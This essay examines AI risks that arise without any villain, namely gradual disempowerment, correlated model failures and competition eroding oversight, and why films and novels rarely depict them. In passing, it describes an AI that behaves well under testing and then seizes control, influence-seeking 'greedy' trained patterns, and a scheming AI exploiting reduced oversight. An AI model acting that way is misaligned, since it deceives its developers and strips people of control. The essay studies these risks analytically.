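# Why AI risks without a villain are hard to dramatize

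## Which AI risks have no villain?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly worry that a person might use an AI system to do harm, such as building a biological weapon, or that a system might pursue goals its makers never wanted. A smaller body of work concerns diffuse structural risks, which are harms that would arise from the way many people, companies and machines interact, although no single one of them intends the harm or could cause it alone. These risks are hard for novelists and filmmakers to dramatize because they have no villain, meaning a character, human or machine, who intends the harm or knowingly uses it to pursue a goal.

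AI risks with and without a villain can both end in a world where people no longer decide anything important. In a takeover story, an AI system behaves well while its developers test it, waits until it has access to enough computers and money, and then seizes control within days. The survivors know who schemed and when they lost control. In a story of drift, nobody lies or attacks anyone. A shipping company lets software choose its suppliers because the software chooses better, and its rivals do the same to keep up. A short-staffed ministry has an AI system draft its regulations, and a few years later opposing lawyers need an AI system to read them. Elections still take place and the shops are full, but votes and purchases have less and less effect.

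In 2019 writers on AI policy commonly sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last link in the chain of causes, the careless engineer or the criminal who got hold of the tool. They proposed adding a structural perspective, and identified structural risks by asking how much the danger would shrink if one person or company had behaved better. The danger of an accident or misuse would shrink a good deal, but a structural risk would barely change because others face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one reading, which historians still dispute, their interlocking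 timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war.

Others have since disagreed about how such a story ends. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people would lose control suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes both parts of his alternative. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. In the second, training can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence until the system around them breaks down, and such patterns partly resemble a villain. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive risks, where an overwhelming event does the damage, from accumulative ones, where smaller harms weaken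 a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. That collapse is dramatic, but by then society is so weak that almost any trigger would cause it.

Structural risks from AI take at least three forms. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there step by step. In correlated failure, many systems fail at once because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. In competitive erosion of oversight, checks on AI weaken because any competitor that keeps them falls behind.

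### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason is that economies, cultures and states have always needed people in order to function, so an institution that ruined its people tended to fail. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. As AI removes the dependence, they argue, people's deliberate steering weakens too.

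In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labor. People therefore do much of the work and create most of the demand. A customer can reliably buy coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody needs her work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, wages shrink and consumers lose some of their influence over what gets produced. Firms would have strong reasons to make this switch, because a company that insists on close human supervision loses to one that delegates to AI. Once workers expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which speeds the change.

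The loss can come in degrees. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but they direct a shrinking share of what happens. Economic growth would look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

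Ideas and customs have so far needed human minds to carry them, and an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on cultural material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. To illustrate what could happen to people, Kulveit and colleagues point to the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists are producing remarkable work with modern tools and media while their cultures remain marginal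 within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise stay lively but have little influence.

Finally, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research about rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so can listen less to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. Human police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government cannot antagonize its own guards too much. An automated force would remove both limits. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become so intricate that citizens could not use them without AI help.

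Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these spheres will keep each other in check, with the state restraining the market and public opinion restraining the state. One is that influence between spheres can also weaken those restraints. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and win rules and attitudes that let it replace more of them.

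Fixing a weakness in one sphere can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money so that people without jobs still have an income, it eases the economic loss. But citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state new power over them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI-made media, it needs the power to decide what counts as acceptable communication, which is dangerous when citizens can no longer easily punish it. People also can't count on one healthy sphere to rescue the others, because the same incentives to use AI act on all of them.

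This argument is based on mechanisms and supported by historical parallels. It includes no measurement showing that human influence has fallen overall, and Kulveit and colleagues treat the lack of such measurements as a problem to solve. They want researchers to track quantities such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Andrew Critch's "production web", a related scenario in which companies automate themselves and trade mainly with one another, is based on the same kind of reasoning.

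### Correlated failure

The second risk is that many institutions' AI systems fail at once because they depend on the same model, which can happen on an ordinary day. Suppose each of ten hospitals has an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten depend on one model and fail exactly when it fails, the chance is 1%.

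| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that no institution fails | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns. An inspector checking the hospitals one at a time would find the same 1% everywhere and have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The shared model even looks better day to day, because there are fewer days with any failure. But about once every hundred days, every hospital fails at once, and no neighbor can take the patients.

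Hospitals can all fail together even if they share only a small part of their risk. Suppose that a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a common fault, which strikes on 0.1% of days and brings down all ten, and the rest is independent. All ten then fail together about once in a thousand days, or a little under three years. If their failures were fully independent, the average wait would be about twenty million times the age of the universe. A small shared fault can therefore account for nearly all the risk of total failure, and it can arise because ten purchasing managers each reasonably bought the best product available.

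Recent measurements suggest that buying from different suppliers is a weaker remedy than one would expect, because language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that share a developer or a base architecture. It was also higher between the more accurate models, so a buyer who picks only good ones may unknowingly give up variety.

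Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means the errors rise and fall together. The average was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

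People often guard against a single model's mistakes by asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions. Some of the agreement probably comes from the exam itself, since well-made wrong options tempt people too.

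None of these experiments measured hospitals or banks failing on the same day, and an institution's staff and procedures may catch a model's error. The experiments therefore provide no figure for the right-hand column of the table, but they do show that the left-hand column poorly describes institutions that rely on several leading models.

### Competitive erosion of oversight

The third risk concerns the people meant to catch such problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use an early example, the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a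 new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

A larger and more disputed case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic pledged to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic issued a third version and dropped the pledge to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the second list on its own.

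The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. Second, politics in Washington had moved toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND thinks would probably need help from the national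 security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset. Several commenters objected on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. A third pointed to the money the company's leaders stood to make. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that there was probably some truth in the complaints, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

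Chris Painter, a director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the change understandable. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit justifies one small concession after another.

Williams and Freund, who disliked the rewrite at first and later warmed to it, add details that complicate both readings. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic kept every existing safeguard but changed the starting point for future ones. It used to start from a high standard and could lower it if others fell short. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honor, but they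 fear that other firms will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also say that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation.

Much of the dispute is over whether anyone is to blame. Anthropic describes a situation that would push any developer the same way, while its critics describe a company that made a promise and then withdrew it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a problem structural suggests no specific person or organization was in the wrong. A company under competitive pressure has an obvious interest in suggesting that. But the pressure can still be real, and Williams and Freund, who criticize Anthropic on several points, think it is. On the facts so far, competition, together with the political climate, loosened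 a promise about future checks but did not remove existing ones.

### Could people notice and turn back?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious objection that people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it. The objection is stronger if AI systems reliably do what their users want, because users could then ask whether they are losing influence, get an honest answer, and get help organizing a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues recommend some measures that depend on this kind of help, including AI delegates that represent a person's interests and better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

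An AI system can serve its user faithfully and still add to the gradual loss of human influence, because users compete with one another. An honest AI adviser tells a factory owner to automate before her rivals do, and the rivals' advisers honestly tell them the same. The early signs may look like good news, such as faster growth, less crime and quicker public services. A remedy means giving up some of what AI offers, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. People would have to reverse the process with votes, strikes and spending power, but the process weakens all three, so a correction that is possible early may not be possible later.

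This reply refutes the claim that well-behaved AI is enough, but it does not show that coordination would fail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe people can still intervene.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 provides a little evidence on both sides. In February the company had noticed the danger, since it described the collective action problem in print, but it dropped the pledge anyway. Then on November 30 it slowed down on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the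 leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic's shares, listed on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). So a company can keep a costly check without investors punishing it, at least for a day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, which is close to what the objectors believe. But he also asks for laws that would bind his competitors, including mandatory testing and measures to control the pace of development. One six-week delay cannot show whether voluntary restraint would last without such laws.

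Real cases also usually involve people who mean harm, or who at least know what they are doing. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. An ambitious president could welcome an automated police force for the same reason that it is dangerous, and an AI system that did want to seize power would have an easier time after competition had reduced the number of people watching it. A schemer can also speed up the drift that makes a takeover possible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thought experiment is still useful in these mixed cases, because taking the schemer out of the story shows how much of the danger is left.

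## How rare are these risks in fiction?

AI is a common subject in films, but most counts of AI films haven't measured how many show harm without a villain. In *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, Stat Significant trained a model to find the AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify each as friend or foe. Nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films have such a character. This method would miss a film about a diffuse structural risk, such as an industry handing its decisions to software one contract at a time, because the story has no AI character to classify.

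### How many AI films are dystopian?

*AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026) describes 169 films in which AI is central to the plot, which Andrew Maynard collected to find out whether AI films are as bleak as people assume. The films date from 1927 to 2026 and come from 31 countries and 21 languages. Maynard started the project after reading Anthropic's claim that dystopian science fiction had taught its models to act "evil". He compiled the collection with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, and checked the work at each step.

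Maynard sorted the films into eight kinds of future. In a dystopia, people live on in a much worse world. A utopia reliably meets their needs, and a protopia keeps improving but never becomes a utopia. In a continuation, AI changes home life but not the structure of the world. AI can also succeed humanity, which Maynard calls inheritance if the film presents it as welcome and supersession if the film presents it as a defeat. Heterogeneous films show several futures side by side, and agonistic films deliberately leave the future contested.

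Dystopias made up 32% of the films, continuations 22% and protopias 12%. The share of dystopias has fallen since 1927, and American films were the least dystopian of those from the five countries or regions studied.

Maynard says the work falls short of publication quality, that other people might sort the films differently, and that Claude was a "not-always-reliable research assistant". Each film counts equally, although a Hollywood blockbuster reaches far more people than a small independent film. The 32% also leaves out some very dark films, because a film in which machines defeat humanity can count as supersession instead.

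The collection can't show how rare stories without a villain are, because it has no code for intent. It records what future results and whether the film presents AI as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex. Its definition of dystopia doesn't separate films in which AI causes the decline, contributes to it or is an instrument of it, as one would need to. A film about a genocidal computer and a film about a town where the inhabitants slowly become unnecessary could both count as dystopias with risky AI. A quiet story about lost influence might even count as a continuation if daily life looks much like the present. Maynard has published the database, so somebody could add a column for intent.

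### Who or what is the threat?

Two other surveys come closer. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) draws on 565 pages of synopses from 113 films. Software sorted passages into six groups based on which words tended to occur together, and the researchers named the groups.

The largest group, "antagonist", made up 27.07% of the classified text. Its typical words include "gun", "shoot" and "run", and much of it comes from the *Terminator* films. Two smaller groups, "rule" (11.78%) and "institution" (8.28%), concern systems more than individual machines. These percentages are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. About a quarter of the text did not fit any group.

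Peiro and colleagues also arranged the material along two axes, from individual to system and from helping humanity to opposing it. Most of the films behind the "system against humanity" corner of the chart have somebody in command, though the label suggests a structural risk. The "rule" group draws mainly on the *Matrix* trilogy, where machines built the system to enslave people, and on *Eagle Eye*, where an AI voice gives the characters orders. The "institution" group includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defense computer takes control of the world. Software that sorts vocabulary can detect a bureaucracy but not whether anyone is running it for a purpose.

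In *Untold AI*, the designer Chris Noessel (2018) listed about 120 films and television shows and asked what each one implies people should do about AI now. Of the 35 lessons he found, the most common was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by "Evil will use AI for Evil" and then "AI will seek to subjugate us".

The lesson closest to gradual disempowerment ranked 19th on the list. It was that people will rely on AI too much and lose skills and some of their humanity. The lesson closest to correlated failure, that copying an AI turns small problems into large ones, ranked 27th. No lesson on the list closely resembles the risk that competition erodes oversight.

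Noessel then compared the lessons with the demands in AI manifestos by researchers and policy groups. He found a match on screen for 22 of the demands and none for 27. The missing ones include managing labor markets that AI has disrupted, giving people a right to human review of an AI's decision, and finding measures that would show when AI's effects are becoming dangerous.

Noessel admits that his method is more craft than science. He also gave *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran for seven seasons, the same weight as a single *Avengers* film, and his list stops in 2018. His ranking still agrees with a more informal judgment in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) that most shows about AI failure follow the pattern of *The Terminator*, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity.

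AI in films also usually has a body. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) reports that Saffari and colleagues examined 134 of the most highly rated science fiction films and found 108 AI robots, 74 of them human-shaped. A human shape makes the AI a character with apparent wishes, though not necessarily a villain, and many of these robots are friendly. But the AI in a structural risk may be a purchasing system that nobody ever sees.

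### Ten works and three tests

A more direct check is to ask three questions about the harm in well-known stories: whether it happens without any character intending it, whether it comes from many separate choices, and whether it builds up without a single decisive event. For a diffuse structural risk, all three answers would be yes. The ratings below are illustrative and don't come from a published study, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

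| Work | Source of the harm | Nobody intends it | Many separate choices | No single deciding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (film, 1984) | A military computer that starts a nuclear war | No | No | No |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | A defense computer that takes control | No | No | No |
| *WarGames* (film, 1983) | A computer that can't tell a game from a war | Yes | Partly | No |
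| *WALL-E* (film, 2008) | Pollution, dependence on machines and an autopilot | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| *Her* (film, 2013) | Emotional dependence on AI companions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Person of Interest* (television, 2011–2016) | A surveillance AI that seeks control | No | Partly | Partly |
| "With Folded Hands" (novelette, 1947) | Robots that protect people from everything | Partly | Partly | Yes |
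| "The Machine Stops" (short story, 1909) | Dependence on a machine that nobody understands | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Player Piano* (novel, 1952) | The automation of nearly all work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (online story, 2022) | An AI that escapes its developers | No | No | No |

Only Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* passes all three tests. Some of the partial passes depend on how strictly one defines a villain. The robots in "With Folded Hands" knowingly take away people's freedom, but they do it to keep people safe. The autopilot in *WALL-E* is following an old order.

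Four of the ten works have no villain, but only two have no deciding event. In *WarGames* nobody wants a nuclear war, yet the story still depends on whether the missiles launch. Writers may therefore find it easier to give up the villain than the climax. Ten hand-picked works can't establish that, but recoding Maynard's 169 films could test it.

### Does the medium matter?

Most of the works in the table that come closest to depicting a structural risk are in print, and all the printed ones are more than seventy years old. This may be due to which titles were chosen for the table. Print also has plenty of machine villains, including AM in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and the TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos*. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* recommends both to screenwriters as models.

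There is better evidence that fiction contains the underlying fears. Baker, in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, discusses a 2019 survey by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who read 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four pairs of hopes and fears. One pair is the hope of a life without work and the fear of becoming obsolete, and another is the hope of power over others and the fear of an AI uprising. Obsolescence is a large part of gradual disempowerment, so the subject is old. But a story about obsolescence can still have a villain, such as a factory owner who enjoys firing people, and the survey doesn't separate those stories from the rest.

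Television has more time than film to show a slow change. *Person of Interest*, which ran for five years, came first when Noessel ranked his titles by how well they matched researchers' concerns and how much critics liked them. Its heroes notice surveillance spreading and people losing control over their own lives. The longer format left time for this structural problem, but the heroes still spend much of the series fighting a villain, an AI that wants absolute control.

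Villains are hardest to avoid in blockbusters, though critics don't seem to dislike the alternative. Noessel averaged the Rotten Tomatoes scores of the titles behind each lesson. Titles in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95%, and only one lesson scored higher. Titles in which AI is inherently evil averaged 64%, and those in which it tries to eliminate humans averaged 55%. Some of these averages may rest on very few titles, and every *Black Mirror* episode has the same score, the one for the whole series. The scores also measure critical approval, which studios may care about less than ticket sales.

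A LessWrong participant who wrote the short story "A Disneyland Without Children" found few concrete stories there about a realistic AI catastrophe. The exceptions were about direct takeover and fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Yet slower catastrophes, such as the one in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, account for much of the danger that many people there foresee. The evidence for this shortage is one person's impression from a couple of years ago. If it was right, commercial pressure can't be the whole reason, since many people who write online fiction about AI risk know the arguments about slow loss of control and don't need to sell tickets.

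### The executives of 2026

In 2025, AI itself was the fashionable screen villain. Hindustan Times' *Hollywood's new favourite villain* cited the Entity, the rogue program in the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, and M3GAN, a killer doll. The doll's second film, *M3GAN 2.0*, also satirized people's dependence on technology, but the plot still required her to defeat a deadlier robot. Several of these films flopped. By October, No Film School was advising screenwriters to consider making AI stand for something else, such as corporate greed or the loss of privacy.

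A year later, the villain was often the person who owned the technology. In *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, Waxman counted six films, documentaries and television shows within a few months. Their subjects include Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, and Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. The type was already familiar in 2023, when The Independent's *When Hollywood needs a movie villain, the tech bro answers* traced it through *Glass Onion*, *Don't Look Up* and *Ex Machina*. But many of the new villains are real people, and Fakti.bg's *How tech billionaires have become Hollywoods new villains* contrasts them with the faceless corporations of earlier science fiction, such as Cyberdyne Systems in the *Terminator* films.

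Blaming a person is sometimes accurate, as with Holmes, who went to prison for fraud. *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, is a harder case. According to The Standard's *Hollywood's fresh take on tech titans*, Haugen exposes, among other practices, how Facebook's algorithms amplified hate speech by keeping users on the platform as long as possible. This resembles Christiano's slow catastrophe of chasing what can be measured, and rival platforms also compete for users' time. But Waxman sees the film's Zuckerberg as having no moral grounding, and a viewer could leave believing that a nicer founder would have fixed the problem.

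The CBS series *Cupertino*, which goes further into AI, follows two lawyers who defend people harmed by the tech elite. In one episode, as Fakti.bg describes it, a drone company tries to blame a programmer for a fatal accident, the kind of blame that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized. In another, an informant wants a company much like Anthropic to put more restrictions on its most powerful model. Competition could easily drive this story about oversight, but in this format the lawyers have an opponent to beat.

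All this attention to executives is reasonable. J.M. Tyree, a professor of cinema, told The Standard that people are worried about power ending up in the hands of a few individuals. Those individuals make choices that matter, and stories about them can show real abuses. Such stories run into difficulty when the same pressure would push the executives' replacements toward the same choices.

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, scheduled for theaters in December, is about the attempt to replace Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive over several days in 2023, when the board fired him and then took him back. Mother Jones' *Is Hollywood finally turning against tech oligarchs?* (2026) reports that Amazon's studio dropped the film in June, shortly after Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Altman says he spoke to nobody at Amazon about it, but the studio could have recognized the awkwardness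 without being told.

Altman also says that, judging by the trailer, the filmmakers weren't "going for accuracy". Guadagnino's own comments are about a narcissist's ability to adapt to his surroundings, which explains only one man. Andrew Garfield, who plays Altman, came closer to a structural explanation when he told Esquire that anyone who takes such a job must be able to dissociate, which would also apply to Altman's successor.

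## Why is a process that nobody directs hard to tell as a story?

An explanation like Garfield's, which would apply to anyone in the job, makes a poor plot, and Hollywood's preference for villains may be only part of the reason. Scholars of narratology, the study of how stories work, have argued that any process nobody directs is hard to tell as a story. The argument comes mainly from the literary theorist H. Porter Abbott, who set it out most fully in 2008.

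### Reasons, crowds and the blank between them

Abbott's argument depends on stories being good at explaining why people act. If a clerk suddenly leaves her desk, somebody could explain this by describing her muscles, but a listener wants to hear that her son's school has just phoned. The narratologist David Herman regards stories as a tool for working out people's reasons for acting. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, an essay that connects his work with Abbott's, reports that Herman often cites the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright held that people see an act as deliberate when they can place it in a story about the person who did it.

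Emergence occurs when many small interactions produce large-scale behavior that no participant aims at. Traffic jams, stock market swings and flocks of birds are common examples. Raipola's *Unnarratable Matter* retells Abbott's main example, the evolution of dolphins. Their ancestor *Ambulocetus*, the "walking whale", lived around 50 million years ago and could both walk and swim. A writer could easily tell the life of one male, who is born, goes hungry, escapes predators, mates and dies, or the history of the whole lineage, in which *Ambulocetus* evolves into one species after another until there are dolphins. Both stories are easy to follow, but nothing the male does counts as turning into a dolphin, and the history of the lineage doesn't explain how one species evolves into another.

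Abbott calls this gap a narrative blank. At the small scale there are far too many causes, because millions of lives affect one another at once and no single life matters much. At the large scale there is a clear pattern, but nobody produced it. More detail doesn't help, because a thousand more biographies of walking whales would still not include a moment when one became a dolphin.

Walsh (2024), in *Chance, Complexity and Narrative*, lists other assumptions that come with narrative, including a point of view and an end toward which events lead. His example is the butterfly effect, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's illustration of how a tiny difference in starting conditions can grow into a large difference in the weather. Lorenz was comparing two whole weather systems, one with the butterfly and one without. In the popular version, the butterfly causes a storm, as if one could follow the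 disturbance from its wings to the first cloud. Walsh blames this misreading on the habit of looking for a chain of events.

Abbott argues that when nobody directs a process, people tend to imagine somebody in charge, which he calls the narrative of centralized control. People often assumed that one bird led a flock until programmers showed that simulated birds can flock without a leader. Brian McAllister (2020), in *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative*, gives the example of intelligent design, which puts a designer in the place of natural selection. People do the same in ordinary language. Raipola points out that a reporter who writes that the market "responded with panic" treats the sum of many trades as if it had a mind.

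Even a writer who sees the problem can have trouble escaping it. In Ambrose Bierce's Civil War story "One of the Missing", a bored Confederate artillery captain fires at what he takes for a group of Union officers. He misses them and brings a farm building down on a Union scout. To explain why the shell landed there, Bierce goes far back into the captain's past and lists many circumstances, any of which could have changed the outcome. Walsh observes that Bierce can express them all together only by inventing a deity who arranged them, and that his tone shows he doesn't believe in the deity.

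### The pacemaker cell

Biologists have had the same trouble with the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which spends much of its life as separate single cells. When food runs out, thousands of them gather, form a slug that crawls away, and turn into a body that releases spores. The cells find each other by releasing and following a chemical attractant. Many biologists thought that special "founder" or "pacemaker" cells started and directed the gathering.

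Evelyn Fox Keller, a biologist who later became a philosopher of science, and the mathematician Lee Segel found that identical cells could manage without a director. Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, asked what happens when a few extra cells collect in one spot by chance. The extra cells release more attractant, which draws in others. Meanwhile cells wander off at random and the attractant breaks down. In the simplest case, where each cell releases attractant at a constant rate, the clump grows if

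*S* × *R* > *W* × *B*

Here *S* is how strongly the cells respond to the attractant, *R* is how fast each cell releases it, *W* is how vigorously the cells wander, and *B* is how fast the attractant breaks down. Early in the cells' lives, the right side is larger and chance clumps dissolve. Later, the cells become more sensitive or release more attractant, and once the left side is larger, almost any small clump can start the gathering. The biologist John Bonner told Keller and Segel that his group had just measured *S* and *R* and found that both rise about a hundredfold around the time the cells gather. The mutants his group had checked, which don't gather, showed no such rise.

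In a 1982 essay, Keller discussed why her colleagues had still preferred the pacemaker. The assumption felt so natural to them, she recalled, that "the question I had begun with simply disappeared". She warned that scientists risk "imposing on nature the very stories we like to hear".

Her example has become a favorite among people who write about emergence, and some of them have embellished it. *Emergent Emergencies* says that Keller and Segel themselves started by assuming a pacemaker, and that the idea was entirely wrong. Their 1970 paper already does without one, but it shows only that special cells aren't necessary to explain how the gathering starts, and leaves open whether they play a part anyway. Biologists also had more reason to suspect a pacemaker than a preference for leaders, since they often saw waves of cells moving in toward a center.

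Later experiments mostly support Keller. De Palo, Yi and Endres (2017), in *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication in Dictyostelium discoideum*, looked at small random deviations in each cell's direction. Neighbors' deviations should match if cells steer by each other, but not if every cell follows a leader. The researchers found evidence that the cells were steering by each other when they began to gather. But Ichimura, Kakizuka and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring rare cellular activity in more than one million cells*, built an instrument for observing a million cells at once, and reported that rare cells, fewer than one in ten thousand, set off events among many others.

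A few cells may therefore matter more than the rest. But a cell that sends the first signal doesn't control what the others do next, just as a skier who sets off an avalanche didn't make the slope steep.

### Where the villain comes in

Suppose an insurance clerk decides claims. Her company buys software that recommends a decision on each one, and at first she checks every recommendation. A rival starts paying claims within a day, so she checks only the recommendations on large claims. When she retires, the company doesn't replace her. The regulator, which has begun to use similar software, finds fewer errors than before. Banks, courts and ministries change in much the same way, and twenty years later hardly anyone can get a decision changed by arguing with a person.

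| Process | What each participant does | What happens overall | Who gets added to the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flock turning | A bird adjusts to its neighbors | The flock changes direction together | A leader bird |
| The evolution of dolphins | An animal feeds, mates and dies | Descendants of land mammals live at sea | A designer |
| Slime mold gathering | A hungry cell moves toward the attractant and releases more | Thousands of cells form one body | A pacemaker cell |
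| AI drift in insurance | A clerk accepts the software's advice to keep up with a rival | People stop deciding claims | A scheming executive or AI |

A screenwriter can add the villain at either scale. At the small scale, the writer can give one of the many participants a special role, like the one given to the pacemaker cell, so that the founder of the software company turns out to have known all along where this would lead. At the large scale, the writer can treat all the participants as a single character, as people do when they say a market panics, so that the programs at all the insurers turn out to be one mind with a plan. Either change would probably improve the film, because the clerk would have somebody to expose and the audience would know whom to blame.

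Adding a villain would also change the remedy. If a pacemaker cell directed the slime mold's gathering, a biologist could prevent it by removing that cell. In Keller and Segel's model, removing any one cell makes little difference. The biologist would have to make all the cells less sensitive to the attractant, or make the attractant break down faster. An audience that sees the founder arrested could conclude that the danger is over, although every insurer still needs to pay claims within a day.

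The comparison with slime mold is limited because the clerk, unlike an amoeba, has plenty of reasons for acting, so the small scale of an AI story gives a writer much more material. Abbott's argument also assumes that nobody plays a leading part. That describes thousands of firms buying software well, but not competition between AI developers. A few people at Anthropic could decide to delay a model by six weeks, and a playwright could put the heads of all its main rivals on one stage. So a story about competition eroding oversight can look much like an ordinary drama of ambition and broken promises.

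Correlated failure also gives a dramatist a disaster that happens on a particular day. The ten hospitals that share a model may have bought it over several years for dull reasons, but they all fail together. Gradual disempowerment has neither a small cast nor such a disaster, so Abbott's argument applies to it most fully.

### A change with no date

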